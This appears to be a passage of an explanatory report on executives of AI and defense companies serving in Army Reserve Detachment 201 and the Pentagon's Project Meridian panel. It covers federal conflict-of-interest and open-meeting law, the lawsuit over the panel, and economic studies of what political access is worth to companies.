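Weil's Army Reserve commission probably did not change OpenAI's decision to sign its agreement. The Pentagon was demanding similar terms from every lab, and OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to agree while its rival was losing the business. Google had no known executive in any of these posts, and it did not publicly refuse either. OpenAI's agreement is the only one that could support the claim that the posts give the government control, because Weil was still an OpenAI executive and an Army Reserve officer when the company signed it.

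### The case nobody has seen

No lab with an executive in a government post is known to have refused the government's terms, so nobody can yet say how the government would treat one that did. Anthropic faced the heaviest government pressure on record, and it had no executive in uniform and no one on the panels.

If Anthropic's chief technology officer had been a lieutenant colonel in Detachment 201 in February 2026, the Army could not have ordered that officer to drop the two bans, for the same reasons that would protect Bosworth. The officer could have argued for the Pentagon's position inside the company, but Amodei had already heard it from Michael for three months and from Hegseth in person. The commission might even have made the company harder to punish, because Hegseth would have been calling it a threat to national security while one of its senior managers advised Army leaders and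 could ask generals for help.

A dispute between SpaceX and the Pentagon could provide better evidence. If SpaceX refused a demand and Hegseth gave it the ultimatum he gave Anthropic, Musk's part in Project Meridian would seem to make little difference. If the Pentagon instead quietly compromised on terms it denied Anthropic, that would be more consistent with the post protecting the company, although the Pentagon might also compromise because it needs SpaceX's rockets and satellites.

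The post may matter more in disputes with other labs. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo against it, now helps run Project Meridian with Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic. Musk joined about seven months after the designation, so his post can't have caused it. But if Michael has to assess another lab's reliability while the study is under way, he will be working closely with one of that lab's rivals.

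## Whether ethics and open-meeting laws keep executives from serving their employers

Elon Musk now works beside the Pentagon official who negotiates with SpaceX's competitors. That is plainly a conflict of interest, but whether it could be illegal depends on Musk's legal status, which the Pentagon has not disclosed. Federal law restricts reserve officers, advisory board members and contractors differently, even when they give the same advice to the same general.

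Two laws matter most. A 1962 criminal statute bars government employees from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), passed in 1972, requires panels of outside advisers to do much of their work in public.

### What section 208 forbids

The criminal statute is section 208 of title 18, the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It applies when all of these conditions hold:

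1. The person is an officer or employee of the executive branch. Special government employees count, including unpaid ones.
2. The person takes part "personally and substantially" in a government matter. Giving advice or making a recommendation is enough.
3. It is a *particular matter*, one that focuses on specific parties or on a distinct class of them.
4. The person knows that the matter affects their own finances, or those of a spouse, minor child, business partner or employer. A company where they are a director, or are negotiating for a job, counts too.

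The link between the decision and the official's financial interest must also be close, according to the government's summary *18 U.S.C. § 208*. An official with such an interest can stay within the law by recusal, which means taking no part in the decision. An official who takes part anyway risks up to a year in prison, or five years if the violation was willful. Prosecutors don't have to show that the advice was bad or that anybody made money from it.

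This law counts advice as taking part in a matter, so the Army's assurance that its officers don't make purchasing decisions is no defense. An officer who urges a general to buy a product from the officer's own company has taken part, even if someone else signs the contract.

Selling stock doesn't by itself remove an officer's conflict of interest, because the employer's interests count as the officer's own. Andrew Bosworth would have to stay out of an Army decision on a Meta contract even if he owned no Meta shares. A venture capitalist such as Sam Pullara may have to stay out of more decisions, because a decision that affects any company in a fund's portfolio can affect the fund and the partners who run it.

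Changing jobs removes some conflicts, but not immediately. For two years after leaving an employer, Pentagon personnel may not work on contracts or similar matters involving it, according to the DoD Standards of Conduct Office's handbook for outside advisers, *An Ethics Guide for Special Government Employees, Including Consultants and Experts* (2024). Kevin Weil left OpenAI in spring 2026, so he should stay out of its contracts until spring 2028. If he still owns OpenAI shares, section 208 applies for as long as he keeps them.

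Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page of federal enforcement data, listed two prosecutions under section 208 for fiscal year 2026 as of August 2026. Ethics officials may be preventing most violations, or prosecutors may seldom pursue them. The Pentagon's guide also tells advisers that relying in good faith on an ethics official's advice will usually protect them from discipline and deter prosecution.

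### From broad policy to a particular matter

Much of the law's effect depends on how narrow a decision is. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) divides particular matters into two kinds. Some, such as contracts, lawsuits and investigations, involve specific parties. Others are matters of "general applicability", which focus on a "discrete and identifiable class" without involving specific parties. Section 208 covers both kinds but not broader policy.

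Under federal ethics rules, for example, setting safety standards for trucks on interstate highways is a particular matter because it focuses on one industry, but changing how all taxpayers calculate depreciation is not.

For harder cases, the Office of Government Ethics' *Identifying Particular Matters of General Applicability* has officials consider how narrow the matter's focus is, whether the affected class is distinct for some independent reason, such as being an industry or a profession, and whether the matter affects that class differently from everyone else. A rule aimed at one industry remains a particular matter even if its purpose is to protect the whole country.

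An idea about future warfare may become a program, then a requirement, and finally a contract with one company. Ethics officials have to decide case by case when it has become narrow enough for the law to apply.

### Exemptions and waivers

The simplest exemption covers small shareholdings. An official can act on a matter involving specific parties while owning up to $15,000 of stock in the companies affected, although the Pentagon's guide warns that even this might look bad. For matters that affect a whole class, the limit is $25,000 in any one company.

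An agency can also waive the law for one person. The official responsible for the appointment must first determine in writing that the person's financial interest isn't substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of their service. Advisory committee members can get a waiver under an easier test, if the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict, so even a very large interest doesn't necessarily disqualify them.

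The Pentagon's guide describes waivers as rare. Anyone can request a copy of one, though an agency may withhold parts of it. But most special government employees file their financial disclosures confidentially. An outsider can therefore learn of a conflict the Pentagon waived much more easily than one it missed.

Another concession, 5 C.F.R. 2640.203(g), lets committee members work on matters of general applicability that affect their outside employer, so long as the matter affects that employer only as part of a class. HHS, the federal health department, tells its advisers that this is the most significant exception for committee members. Someone from a drone company could advise on safety rules for all drones, but not on a rule that would hurt only the company's main rival. The concession covers interests that come from the job but not stock in the employer, so a founder or senior executive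 with a large shareholding would usually need a waiver as well.

### How the law classes a reservist

Under Section 202 of the same title of the U.S. Code, a reserve officer is a special government employee "while on active duty solely for training". An officer who volunteers for an extended tour of more than 130 days counts as a full government officer and faces stricter rules. An officer called up involuntarily remains a special government employee however long the tour lasts. According to a summary by the Office of Government Ethics, the D.C. Circuit decided that a reservist who stayed on active duty past 130 days was a regular officer, unless an exception applied, and so faced the full restrictions on taking pay to represent others before the government.

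These conflict-of-interest statutes don't apply to enlisted members, so section 208 would not have covered the executives if the Army had brought them in as privates.

The law may also have a gap for officers. Reservists also serve in shorter periods of "inactive-duty training", which military law does not treat as active duty and section 202 doesn't mention. Some of Detachment 201's remote advisory work may fall into that category. The Pentagon's own ethics rules have long covered reservists whenever they perform official duties, and the Army clearly expects these officers to follow conflict-of-interest law. But a defense lawyer in a criminal case would probably bring up the omission in section 202.

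How officers spread out their service also affects how many of their 130 days they use, because the Pentagon's guide counts any day of substantive work as a full day. An officer who did the minimum 112 hours in one-hour calls would use 112 days, and one who did the same work in eight-hour days would use 14.

Special government employees who serve more than 60 days at the Pentagon in a year may not represent anyone else in a contract or similar matter pending there. Those who serve less face that ban only on matters they worked on for the government. An officer who serves only two weeks can advise Army leaders in March and try to sell them his company's software in April, if the sale is a different matter and he doesn't use his rank to make it. His company can keep paying him throughout, because the law against outside salaries for government officials exempts special government employees.

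### Three jobs for a shareholder in uniform

Shyam Sankar reportedly holds more than $200 million in Palantir stock and options. Suppose a lieutenant colonel in the reserve holds the same amount in a company that sells drone software to the Army. The Army could ask this officer for help at several stages.

If the task is to judge the company's bid for a contract, the officer must refuse. The officer's $200 million holding is more than 13,000 times the $15,000 limit, and the bid involves a specific party, the officer's employer. In a quiz question in the Pentagon's guide, even an adviser with $16,000 of stock in a bidder can't evaluate the contract. A waiver would require someone to certify that the holding was unlikely to affect the officer's service.

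It is less clear whether an officer may help draft a requirement. Suppose the Army wants software that lets one soldier control fifty drones, and four companies could supply it. Makers of such software are a distinct class, so the requirement is probably a particular matter, and its wording will affect each company's chances. Careful ethics officials would keep the officer out of the drafting. The officer's lawyer might reply that the financial effect is too remote, because Congress may never fund the program and another company may win.

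The guide gives some support to the stricter view. It bars an adviser from discussing whether to continue a weapons program if the adviser works for the manufacturer. However, the example doesn't quite settle the question, because a new requirement, unlike an existing program, doesn't have a manufacturer yet.

An advisory board member who worked for the same company but owned no stock in it could probably help draft the requirement, because the company would be one of four in the class. That would change if the draft included a capability that only the employer's product had.

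Advising on drone strategy is the easiest of the three to justify legally. Whether the Army should rely more on drones and less on tanks and infantry affects the whole force, so it would usually count as broad policy. In that case, Section 208 doesn't apply, whatever the officer owns. It could apply if the discussion narrowed to, say, how much the Army should spend on commercial drone software.

| Task | Reserve officer with $200 million in the supplier | Advisory board member who works for the supplier but owns no stock |
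|---|---|---|
| Judging the supplier's bid | Barred | Barred |
| Drafting a requirement that four firms could meet | Probably barred | Probably allowed |
| Advising on drone strategy in general | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |

The law is strictest about the decision that may matter least to the company. Suppose that the bid is worth $100 million, while the new strategy leads the Army to spend an extra $10 billion on drones and the company wins a tenth of it. The officer must leave the room when colleagues discuss the bid but can stay for the strategy decision, which is worth $1 billion to the company. The law therefore leaves room for advisers to enlarge their companies' markets, as critics worry they will.

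Congress left broad policy out of the conflict-of-interest law because nearly everybody who understands an industry has some stake in it, and disqualifying them all would leave the government with advisers who knew much less. But the exception is generous to an adviser with a $200 million stake. An agency that wants more protection has to impose its own limits, as the Army did when it kept Sankar away from AI programs.

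### The two reports about recusal

In June 2025, Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* reported that the first four officers would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Pentagon. A year later, Army spokesperson Lt. Col. Orlando Howard told reporters that recusal from "any matter affecting the financial interests" of the members was mandatory, according to The Next Web.

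These reports seem to conflict because they mostly cover different jobs. The 2025 article was about the executives' future defense business, and Howard was describing their work for the Army. Section 208 restricts only what people do as government officers. Sankar can therefore help Palantir negotiate with the Pentagon, within the limits on representing a company, but he can't evaluate Palantir's offer on the Army's behalf.

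The Army's explanation also changed. When reporters asked in 2025 what oversight the unit had, spokesman Steve Warren said that the officers did not make acquisition decisions and that the Army had no interest in favoring one company. The article found almost no systematic oversight of potential conflicts. By 2026 the Army cited its disclosure forms, ethics training and legal reviews. It may have added safeguards after the criticism, or only explained existing ones better. Either way, section 208 was already in force when the four took the oath, and the Army could not have excused them from it without waivers.

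Howard's statement would go beyond the law if he meant it literally. "Any matter" would include broad strategy, and Sankar would have to stay out of many discussions of autonomous weapons because they could affect Palantir's sales. Howard was more likely summarizing the statute. A list of the assignments that Army lawyers rejected would settle this, but the Army hasn't published one.

### Contractors and Project Meridian

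Section 208 does not cover contractors. WXXI News reports that the Pentagon would not say whether Musk and Palmer Luckey had joined Project Meridian as special government employees or as contractors. Musk was a special government employee in 2025, when he led the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), but that does not establish his status on Project Meridian.

If they are special government employees, they can discuss how warfare may change but would need waivers to recommend, for example, that the Pentagon expand a particular SpaceX satellite network. If they are contractors, they can make that recommendation without breaking section 208, but would be subject to whatever conditions their agreements contain, none of which are public.

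MITRE is supposed to supply the missing protection, but the Pentagon has not described the safeguards it says MITRE will apply. Federal purchasing rules generally bar a contractor that writes a system's specifications from also supplying the system. That restriction may not apply to SpaceX or Anduril, which would be the sellers, because MITRE holds the contract for this study.

MITRE has also invited the public to submit ideas. It promised that taking part would bring no advantage in current or future government purchases, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). That promise can keep officials from giving a participant extra credit when they score bids, but panel members still learn about the military's plans and can still recommend their own companies' products.

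### What FACA requires

Openness can partly make up for weak conflict rules, because outsiders can judge a recommendation better if they know who made it and what else the panel considered. According to a complaint quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of Interior*, FACA applies when agencies "establish or use non-federal bodies" to get advice. The agency must consult the General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, on whether the panel is in the public interest, announce the panel in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and file a charter. It must then give notice of meetings, open them unless it justifies the closure in writing, and let people see the records.

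The act is also supposed to protect the advice itself. According to ACUS's *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), panels should be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and agencies must make sure that neither the appointing official nor "any special interest" inappropriately influences the advice.

Plaintiffs have found the balance requirement hard to enforce. Public Citizen, one of the groups now suing over Project Meridian, once claimed that a federal food safety committee had too many industry members and too few consumer advocates. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in 1989, and one of the judges thought that courts had no workable way to decide such questions.

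A board can comply with the act and still discuss secrets in private. The Pentagon's Science, Technology and Innovation Board closed its session on Kwajalein Atoll to the public, but the Pentagon had published the board's charter and the names of its members, and it gave notice of the meeting and its subject. People who distrust the board therefore at least know whom to question and on what subject.

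### The lawsuit over Project Meridian

El Cronista (2026) reports that the panel has 21 members, 19 of them from the private sector according to the lawsuit. They include Safra Catz of the software company Oracle. Drudge Retort's *Lawsuit Says Pentagon's Warfare Panel Lacks Transparency*, which carries text from Military Times, counts Musk, Luckey, Newt Gingrich and 19 others, for a total of 22. An official membership list, like those FACA panels publish, would resolve the discrepancy.

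Other members run or work for companies that could gain from the study. Saronic builds autonomous ships, Hadrian makes parts in automated factories, and Agility Robotics makes humanoid robots. Several members invest in defense companies, and SpaceX and Anduril hold billions of dollars in Pentagon contracts. The panel also includes senior defense officials from Trump's first term and a former head of Army Futures Command, according to Defense Daily's *Tech Execs, Former Defense Officials Picked For Pentagon's Project Meridian*. That command planned the Army's modernization until October 2025, when the Army merged it with its training command.

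On 2 November 2026 three watchdog groups, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight, sued the Pentagon, Hegseth and Emil Michael in the federal district court in Washington. Their complaint alleges that the Pentagon skipped nearly every step the act requires. According to MeriTalk, the complaint says the Pentagon published no notice of the panel's creation, filed no charter, announced no meetings, opened none of them and gave no written reasons for closing them. The panel had met at least twice before the suit.

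The groups want the court to cancel Hegseth's memo of 30 September and stop the panel from meeting until it complies. They also want the Pentagon to release the records and not use any advice from the panel in the meantime. The Pentagon told MeriTalk that it does not comment on litigation.

On 16 November the groups asked for a quick ruling on the whole case and an injunction to protect the records. The Pentagon answered that no court order was needed because it had already promised to keep the material relevant to the lawsuit. Judge Amy Berman Jackson disagreed in a seven-page order on 23 November, describing the panel's work as "entirely opaque and closed to the public", IBTimes UK reports. She was particularly concerned about documents held by MITRE, because nobody had shown the court how long the company keeps its files. She thought the Pentagon was asking her to trust it with no way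 to check, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*.

Her order covers emails, text messages, drafts, studies, meeting notes, recordings and the ideas people sent to MITRE. She gave the Pentagon two days to confirm that its staff, the panel's members and MITRE had received the order. She denied the request for an injunction as unnecessary because the order already protected the records.

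The order helps the plaintiffs less than the headlines suggested. It doesn't require the Pentagon to release anything, decide whether FACA applies, or stop the study, whose public report of up to 30 pages is due on 28 January 2027. If Jackson rules for the plaintiffs after that date, the Pentagon will already have the advice. The D.C. Circuit has treated a ban on using a panel's advice as a last resort, so a late victory may bring no more than publication of the records.

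### Whether hiring MITRE takes the panel outside the act

The Pentagon says MITRE is "responsible for the analysis and recommendations," which could be a defense under open-meeting laws. If a private contractor runs a panel, the government may not have established or used it in the legal sense.

The best precedent for this is *Food Chemical News v. Young*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 1990. The Food and Drug Administration had hired a federation of scientific societies to advise it on food and cosmetic safety, and the federation set up a panel of experts. A trade publisher sued to get into the panel's meetings and lost, because the federation, not the agency, had created the panel, chosen its members, set its agenda and managed it. The same court later went further, holding that the Federal Advisory Committee Act didn't cover a review panel run by an Environmental Protection Agency contractor,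 even though the agency had suggested names for it, because influence over a panel isn't the same as control.

Both decisions bind Jackson, but the public facts about Project Meridian look different. Hegseth created the project by memo, set its questions and deadline, and announced its three leaders himself. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon chose MITRE after the announcement. The Pentagon published a photograph of what it called the first meeting of the full board, on 1 October, one day after Hegseth's speech. MITRE could hardly have recruited some twenty executives and former officials overnight, so the Pentagon probably chose them, unless MITRE was working on the project well before the announcement.

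The government has a better argument based on MITRE's description, which says the outside experts will "meet regularly to inform the development of strategic recommendations". The Pentagon could claim that the panel's members advise MITRE, whose analysts then form their own conclusions and advise the Pentagon. That claim will be stronger if the drafts show MITRE's staff doing the analysis and rejecting some of what Musk and Luckey propose. But Hegseth called the three men leaders of the project, and the plaintiffs need to show only that the government established the panel, even if a contractor manages it day to day.

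The government used other defenses in 2025, when several groups argued that DOGE was an illegal advisory committee. It told the court that FACA gives private parties no right to sue and that the plaintiffs had not described a body with fixed membership that gave advice as a group, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*. Those defenses would be harder to use for Project Meridian because the new complaint also relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful agency decisions, and because this panel has named members and must give Hegseth a joint report.

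### Advice from people in uniform

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) exempts a committee if all its members are full-time or permanent part-time officers or employees of the federal government. A reserve officer with an eight-year contract seems to count as a permanent part-time officer. If so, the Army can get group advice from Detachment 201 without a charter, public notices or balanced membership, all of which it would need if the same seven people advised it as civilians.

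The text of the law makes this less certain. Under section 2105(d) of title 5, reserve service does not make someone a federal employee while they are off active duty or on active duty for training. The conflict-of-interest statute expressly overrides that provision, so section 208 can reach a reservist in training. FACA has no similar override. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the officers are government employees under the ethics law but not under FACA, and that the exemption doesn't apply to them.

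The Army could also answer that Detachment 201 is a military unit whose members give individual advice on separate projects. Courts have generally treated individual advice as outside the act. But the Army, as quoted by The Next Web, has described the work as "collaborative advisory and brainstorming sessions", which sounds more like a committee. A court would ask whether the officers agree on recommendations together or each help a different office.

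No court appears to have ruled on whether the exemption covers a unit like this one. The Army gave other reasons for commissioning the executives, and there is no evidence that it did so to avoid FACA. If the exemption does apply, anyone who wants to know what the officers recommended will have to file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which allows agencies to withhold many drafts and internal deliberations.

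## What studies of political access find about contracts and company value

Conflict-of-interest law leaves executives free to give the Pentagon broad advice that could enlarge their own companies' markets. Nobody has measured whether Detachment 201 or Project Meridian has had that effect. But economists have studied similar links for more than 25 years, such as executives taking government jobs or visiting the White House, and companies hiring former officials. In most of these studies the connected companies did better than others, but it is much harder to show that the connection was the reason.

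### Reading a share price

Many of these studies are event studies, which use the change in a company's share price to measure how much investors think a piece of news is worth. If the president gives a company's executive a powerful post and investors expect this to raise the company's profits, the price should rise as soon as they hear about it.

Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so researchers use the shares' usual movement with the market to predict their return on the day of the news. Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1.2 percent when the market rises 1 percent. On the day of the appointment, the market rises 1 percent and the shares rise 2 percent. The difference of 0.8 percentage points is the *abnormal return*. One such figure means little because share prices move for many reasons, so researchers average over many events and hope that the unrelated news cancels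 out.

Hillman, Zardkoohi and Bierman (1999) used this method in *Corporate political strategies and firm performance* to study companies whose representatives had gone to serve in the US government. They found that the service raised the companies' value. Investors may have expected the companies to gain information, access or influence, but share prices can't show which.

In *The Value of the Revolving Door*, Luechinger and Moser (2012) measured how share prices responded to Pentagon appointments. They looked at every Senate-confirmed Pentagon post from George H. W. Bush's administration to Obama's and found 85 usable announcements about people with recent ties to a listed company. On the day of the announcement, the companies' shares rose by an average of 0.82 percent more than expected. The average was 1.2 percent when the press had not already singled out the appointee as the likely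 choice.

They checked this result by moving each announcement back by 30 to 150 trading days, and the effect disappeared, as it should on dates when nothing had happened. An appointee from one defense company might be good news for the whole industry, so they also subtracted industry-wide movements, which reduced the rise only slightly. Shares still rose by 0.93 percent in the 19 cases where the appointee had already left the company, which suggests that investors were not just glad to see an executive leave.

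The gains could have a cause other than conflicts of interest, though Luechinger and Moser find it "hard to think of other reasons." Investors may take an appointment as a sign that Washington already favors the company. The sample is also small, and the appointees had far more power than advisers such as the members of Detachment 201, who cannot approve mergers. John Deutch, for example, had sat on an advisory board at the weapons maker Martin Marietta. As a senior Pentagon official, he approved a rule that let the Pentagon help pay for mergers, and later approved Martin Marietta's merger with Lockheed, which cost the Pentagon more than $1 billion.

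Ties to a high official don't always affect a company's share price. Luechinger and Moser cite earlier work in which share prices of companies with ties to Vice President Dick Cheney hardly reacted to news about his health. Other researchers found large gains for companies with ties to Timothy Geithner when Obama chose him as Treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis.

Investors often anticipate an appointment, so the share price rise on the day understates its value. *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door* (Koch, Luechinger and Moser, 2024) corrects for this with betting odds on who would join the first Trump cabinet and the Biden cabinet. If the odds of an appointment rise from 80 to 100 percent and the shares gain 0.2 percent, the whole appointment is worth about 1 percent, since investors had already priced in most of it. The study found large gains for the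 nominees' companies and modest falls for those of the runners-up, who are a good comparison because they were also prominent enough for a president to consider. *Executives in Politics* reports a gain of 1.4 percent within three days for companies whose executives won federal elections.

### What a White House meeting is worth in dollars

Detachment 201's officers hold no such office, so a study of meetings may be a better guide. Brown and Huang (2017), in *All the President's Friends*, matched the Obama White House visitor logs to executives at 1,500 listed US companies and found 2,286 meetings between 2009 and 2015. The companies' shares beat the market by an average of 0.865 percent from ten trading days before a meeting to forty trading days after it.

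The average company in their contract calculation was worth $35.9 billion, so the gain in dollars was:

$35.9 billion × 0.00865 ≈ $310 million

In the published version of the paper, Brown and Huang count 2,401 meetings and use a window of only twelve days, from the day before the meeting to ten days after. They find a gain of 0.38 percent, or about $136 million for a company of the same size. A long window gives investors time to learn about a meeting, which matters because the White House released its logs three months late. But it also picks up more unrelated good news, so the shorter window is probably the safer guide.

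Brown and Huang also estimated how much of the gain came from government contracts. In the year after a meeting, the visiting company's contracts grew more than those of a similar company with no visit, by an amount equal to 0.746 percent of its sales. For a company with average sales of $37.9 billion, that is about $283 million in extra contracts. At a typical profit margin of 12 percent, those contracts would earn about $34 million, only 11 percent of the $310 million gain. About two-thirds of the extra contract money came from awards made without full competition.

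The visiting companies also received more favorable news from regulators, and political uncertainty held back their investment less than before. The investment result would make sense if executives learned about the government's plans. Project Meridian's members could gain the same advantage from seeing the military services' plans.

### Large companies get both the invitation and the contract

Companies that got into the White House made up about 11 percent of Brown and Huang's sample but 40 percent of its market value. They also spent more on lobbying, gave more to Obama's campaigns and already had more government contracts. A large company with existing contracts is more likely to win the next one, because it has the factories, the staff with security clearances and the lawyers who understand federal purchasing rules.

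The same problem affects any estimate of what Palantir gained from Shyam Sankar's Army commission. Palantir was already a successful military supplier when he was commissioned, and it would probably have kept winning contracts if he had stayed a civilian. Anyone who simply compared companies with and without an executive in uniform would mistake Palantir's long-standing advantages for effects of the commission.

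Brown and Huang mainly addressed differences between companies by pairing each visiting company with a non-visiting one that was similar in size, industry, lobbying, donations and past contracts. This accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. For example, if a company has just built an excellent drone, officials may invite its chief executive and buy the drone, and the data won't show that the drone was the reason for both.

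The study also found no gain from 24 cancelled meetings. That is what one would expect if the meeting itself mattered, but 24 cases are too few to be confident.

The 2016 election gave Brown and Huang a better test than White House visits, because executives can choose to visit when business is going well but can't choose when an election happens. Most people also expected Hillary Clinton to win. In the three days after Donald Trump's victory, shares of companies with access to the Obama White House fell by about 0.70 percent relative to those of similar companies without it. Investors might have expected Trump's policies to hurt those companies for other reasons, although Brown and Huang controlled for industry, donations, lobbying and contracts. If access loses its value when the people in power change, an eight-year reserve commission may be worth much less to a company after the generals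 and officials who know the officer have left.

The researchers could not tell whether officials did favors for the executives or the executives gave officials useful information. Either would raise a company's value.

### Executives who serve part-time

The closest match to Detachment 201 is Britain's use of outside directors on the boards that oversee government departments and agencies. Many of these directors are current business executives. The government pays them up to £20,000 to attend five to eight meetings a year, and a conflict of interest doesn't disqualify a candidate.

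Andrews and Fahey (2025), in *Business executives' service on UK government boards and firm performance*, combined the board membership of 26 departments and 100 agencies with the accounts of 2,049 companies from 2008 to 2021. They largely compared each company with itself in different years, which removes the effect of its permanent advantages. In the year after a company had at least one executive on a government board, it tended to have higher sales and profits and to pay less tax. They estimate that a first appointment is worth about £24.4 million a year in extra profit after tax, and £8.9 million in lower tax.

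These are large gains for a few meetings a year, and there are several reasons to doubt them:

- Companies with higher sales and pre-tax profits were more likely to have an executive on a board the following year, so success may have led to the seat. Andrews and Fahey think this does not threaten their result, because profits did not predict how many executives a company had on boards.
- When directors did not say in which years they had worked for a company, Andrews and Fahey counted them as its executives throughout the period. That blurs the timing on which the comparison depends.
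- The gains in sales, profit and tax came almost entirely from companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London stock market. Yet the paper puts the extra after-tax profit of a FTSE 100 company, compared with a smaller one, at only £264,000. That is hard to square with an average gain of £24.4 million.

British directors help oversee a department, and the lead director can recommend that the prime minister remove the department's top official. Lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201 have no comparable power over the Army.

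The United States has many more part-time advisers than Britain has outside directors. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (2020) counts more than 1,000 federal advisory committees with over 75,000 members, more than ten times the number of political appointees. Little research exists on what the members' employers gain.

Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, studied the Food and Drug Administration's advisory panels on new drugs, whose members sometimes have financial ties to drug companies. They found that panel meetings had little or no detectable effect on the share prices of the companies under review. This may mean that a biased member can't do much for a company, but it could also mean that investors had already guessed the outcome. The companies studied also need not employ anyone on the panel.

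Brown and Huang still found gains from White House visits after removing 91 visits that were meetings of the president's advisory boards, so those boards do not explain the gains. The test doesn't show whether the boards brought any gains of their own.

Linus Siming studied business leaders who gave up political access by resigning from President Trump's advisory councils during his first term. Shareholders reacted badly, which suggests that the seats were worth something. But the executives were also taking a public stand against a president, and investors may have feared his anger more than the loss of the seats. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 showed that such a fear can be reasonable.

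### Connections and defense contracts

Three studies look directly at contracts. *The Lion's Share* (Ağca and Igan, 2023) uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a natural experiment. Defense contracts rose from $170 billion in fiscal year 2002 to $212 billion in 2003, for reasons unrelated to any company's connections. If connections don't matter, the new money should have gone to connected and unconnected companies in similar proportions.

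After the September 11 attacks, contracts rose by 55 percent at companies whose board members had ties to the Pentagon and by 14 percent at companies without them, according to Ağca and Igan's own summary. A typical company had $1.9 million in contracts before the attacks, so the difference was worth about $767,000. Some of the board members had served on the old Defense Science Board, the closest match in these studies to the panels on which technology executives now sit.

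Among companies that lobbied, Ağca and Igan found that smaller ones and those with weaker operating results gained more. This suggests that connected companies didn't gain just because they were best able to supply a war, since large, well-run companies should then have gained the most. Lobbying also brought larger gains where contracts received less scrutiny. But a small company with weak results could still have happened to make something the Army suddenly needed in Afghanistan. The working-paper version, *The Lion's Share* (2022), states that the data can't establish a causal link.

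*Political Connections and Government Contracting* (Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov, 2024) studied contracts in 27 countries from 2009 to 2017. Companies with a former member of the buying country's military in management won defense contracts about 40 percent larger. The contracts were 88 percent larger if that person had held high rank and 26 percent larger if not. To separate the person's effect from the company's, the researchers looked at what happened when a connected manager or director died or retired, since a company's size and skill don't usually change on that day.

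The effect of rank probably doesn't carry over to Detachment 201. A retired general has spent decades with the people who now run the military, while Bob McGrew became a lieutenant colonel in one day. Connections in general also had a much weaker effect on government contracts in countries with more effective governments. The effect fell from 63 percent to 9 percent with a one-standard-deviation increase in government effectiveness, so an average across 27 countries may overstate the effect in the United States.

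The largest study, Emery and Faccio's *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, traced the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 companies between 2000 and 2018 to find those who had worked at any of 187 federal agencies. After a company hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its yearly chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74 to 87 percent higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. Hiring people who had left longer ago, typically about 14 years, brought no such gain.

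The chance of a contract was already 75 percent higher in the year before the new employee arrived. One explanation is that officials corruptly steer contracts to a future employer. Another is that companies which expect more work from an agency hire people who know how it operates. Emery and Faccio prefer the second, partly because they found no early increase for presidential appointees, who have the most power to do favors. The early increase also largely disappeared when they compared the companies with similar ones that had made no such hire, but the later gain remained.

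A former official's knowledge can still raise costs for taxpayers. Companies with a recent official on staff renegotiated 2.10 percent of their contracts to a higher price, by an average of 238 percent of the original value. Other companies did so for 0.86 percent of their contracts, by an average of 188 percent. The expected extra cost was therefore 5.0 percent of contract value for companies with a recent official and 1.6 percent for the others. On the $813 billion in contracts signed by companies with a recent official, the difference comes to about $27.5 billion. The extra renegotiations were mostly on simple fixed-price contracts, so complicated projects don't explain them.

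Emery and Faccio call their findings descriptive, and they can't rule out that something else led a company both to hire from an agency and to win its contracts. Daniel Driscoll, the Army secretary who welcomed the first four executives and later moved to OpenAI, fits their pattern better than the reservists do. But their finding that only recent knowledge benefits companies is relevant to Detachment 201, whose members learn how the Army works and return to their companies the same week.

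### What carries over to seven officers and a 120-day panel

The people in these studies differ from the current post holders in how long they dealt with the government and what they could decide.

| Group | Kept a company job | Contact with government | Power over decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon appointees (Luechinger and Moser) | No | Full-time | Ran offices and programs |
| White House visitors (Brown and Huang) | Yes | One or more meetings | None |
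| UK board members (Andrews and Fahey) | Yes | Five to eight meetings a year | Helped to oversee a department or agency |
| Former officials (Emery and Faccio) | Took one after leaving | Typically years, before the move | None after leaving |
| Detachment 201 | Mostly | At least 112 hours a year | Advice only |
| Project Meridian's leaders from industry | Yes | 120-day study | Advice only |

The reserve officers seem to fall between the White House visitors and the British directors. They see more of the government than the visitors do, and over a longer time, but the people they meet are less powerful. This evidence suggests that their employers are more likely to gain modestly than not at all, but a gain as large as the one for Pentagon appointees is unlikely. Project Meridian is harder to compare because none of these studies covered a panel with such a broad task. The project is short,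 but its members advise on which weapons the country will buy for decades.

The percentages also can't simply be applied to much larger companies. For a company worth $1 trillion, 0.38 percent is $3.8 billion, and it is hard to believe that one officer's fourteen days a year are worth that much. A contract that matters a lot to a $36 billion company would barely show in Meta's accounts.

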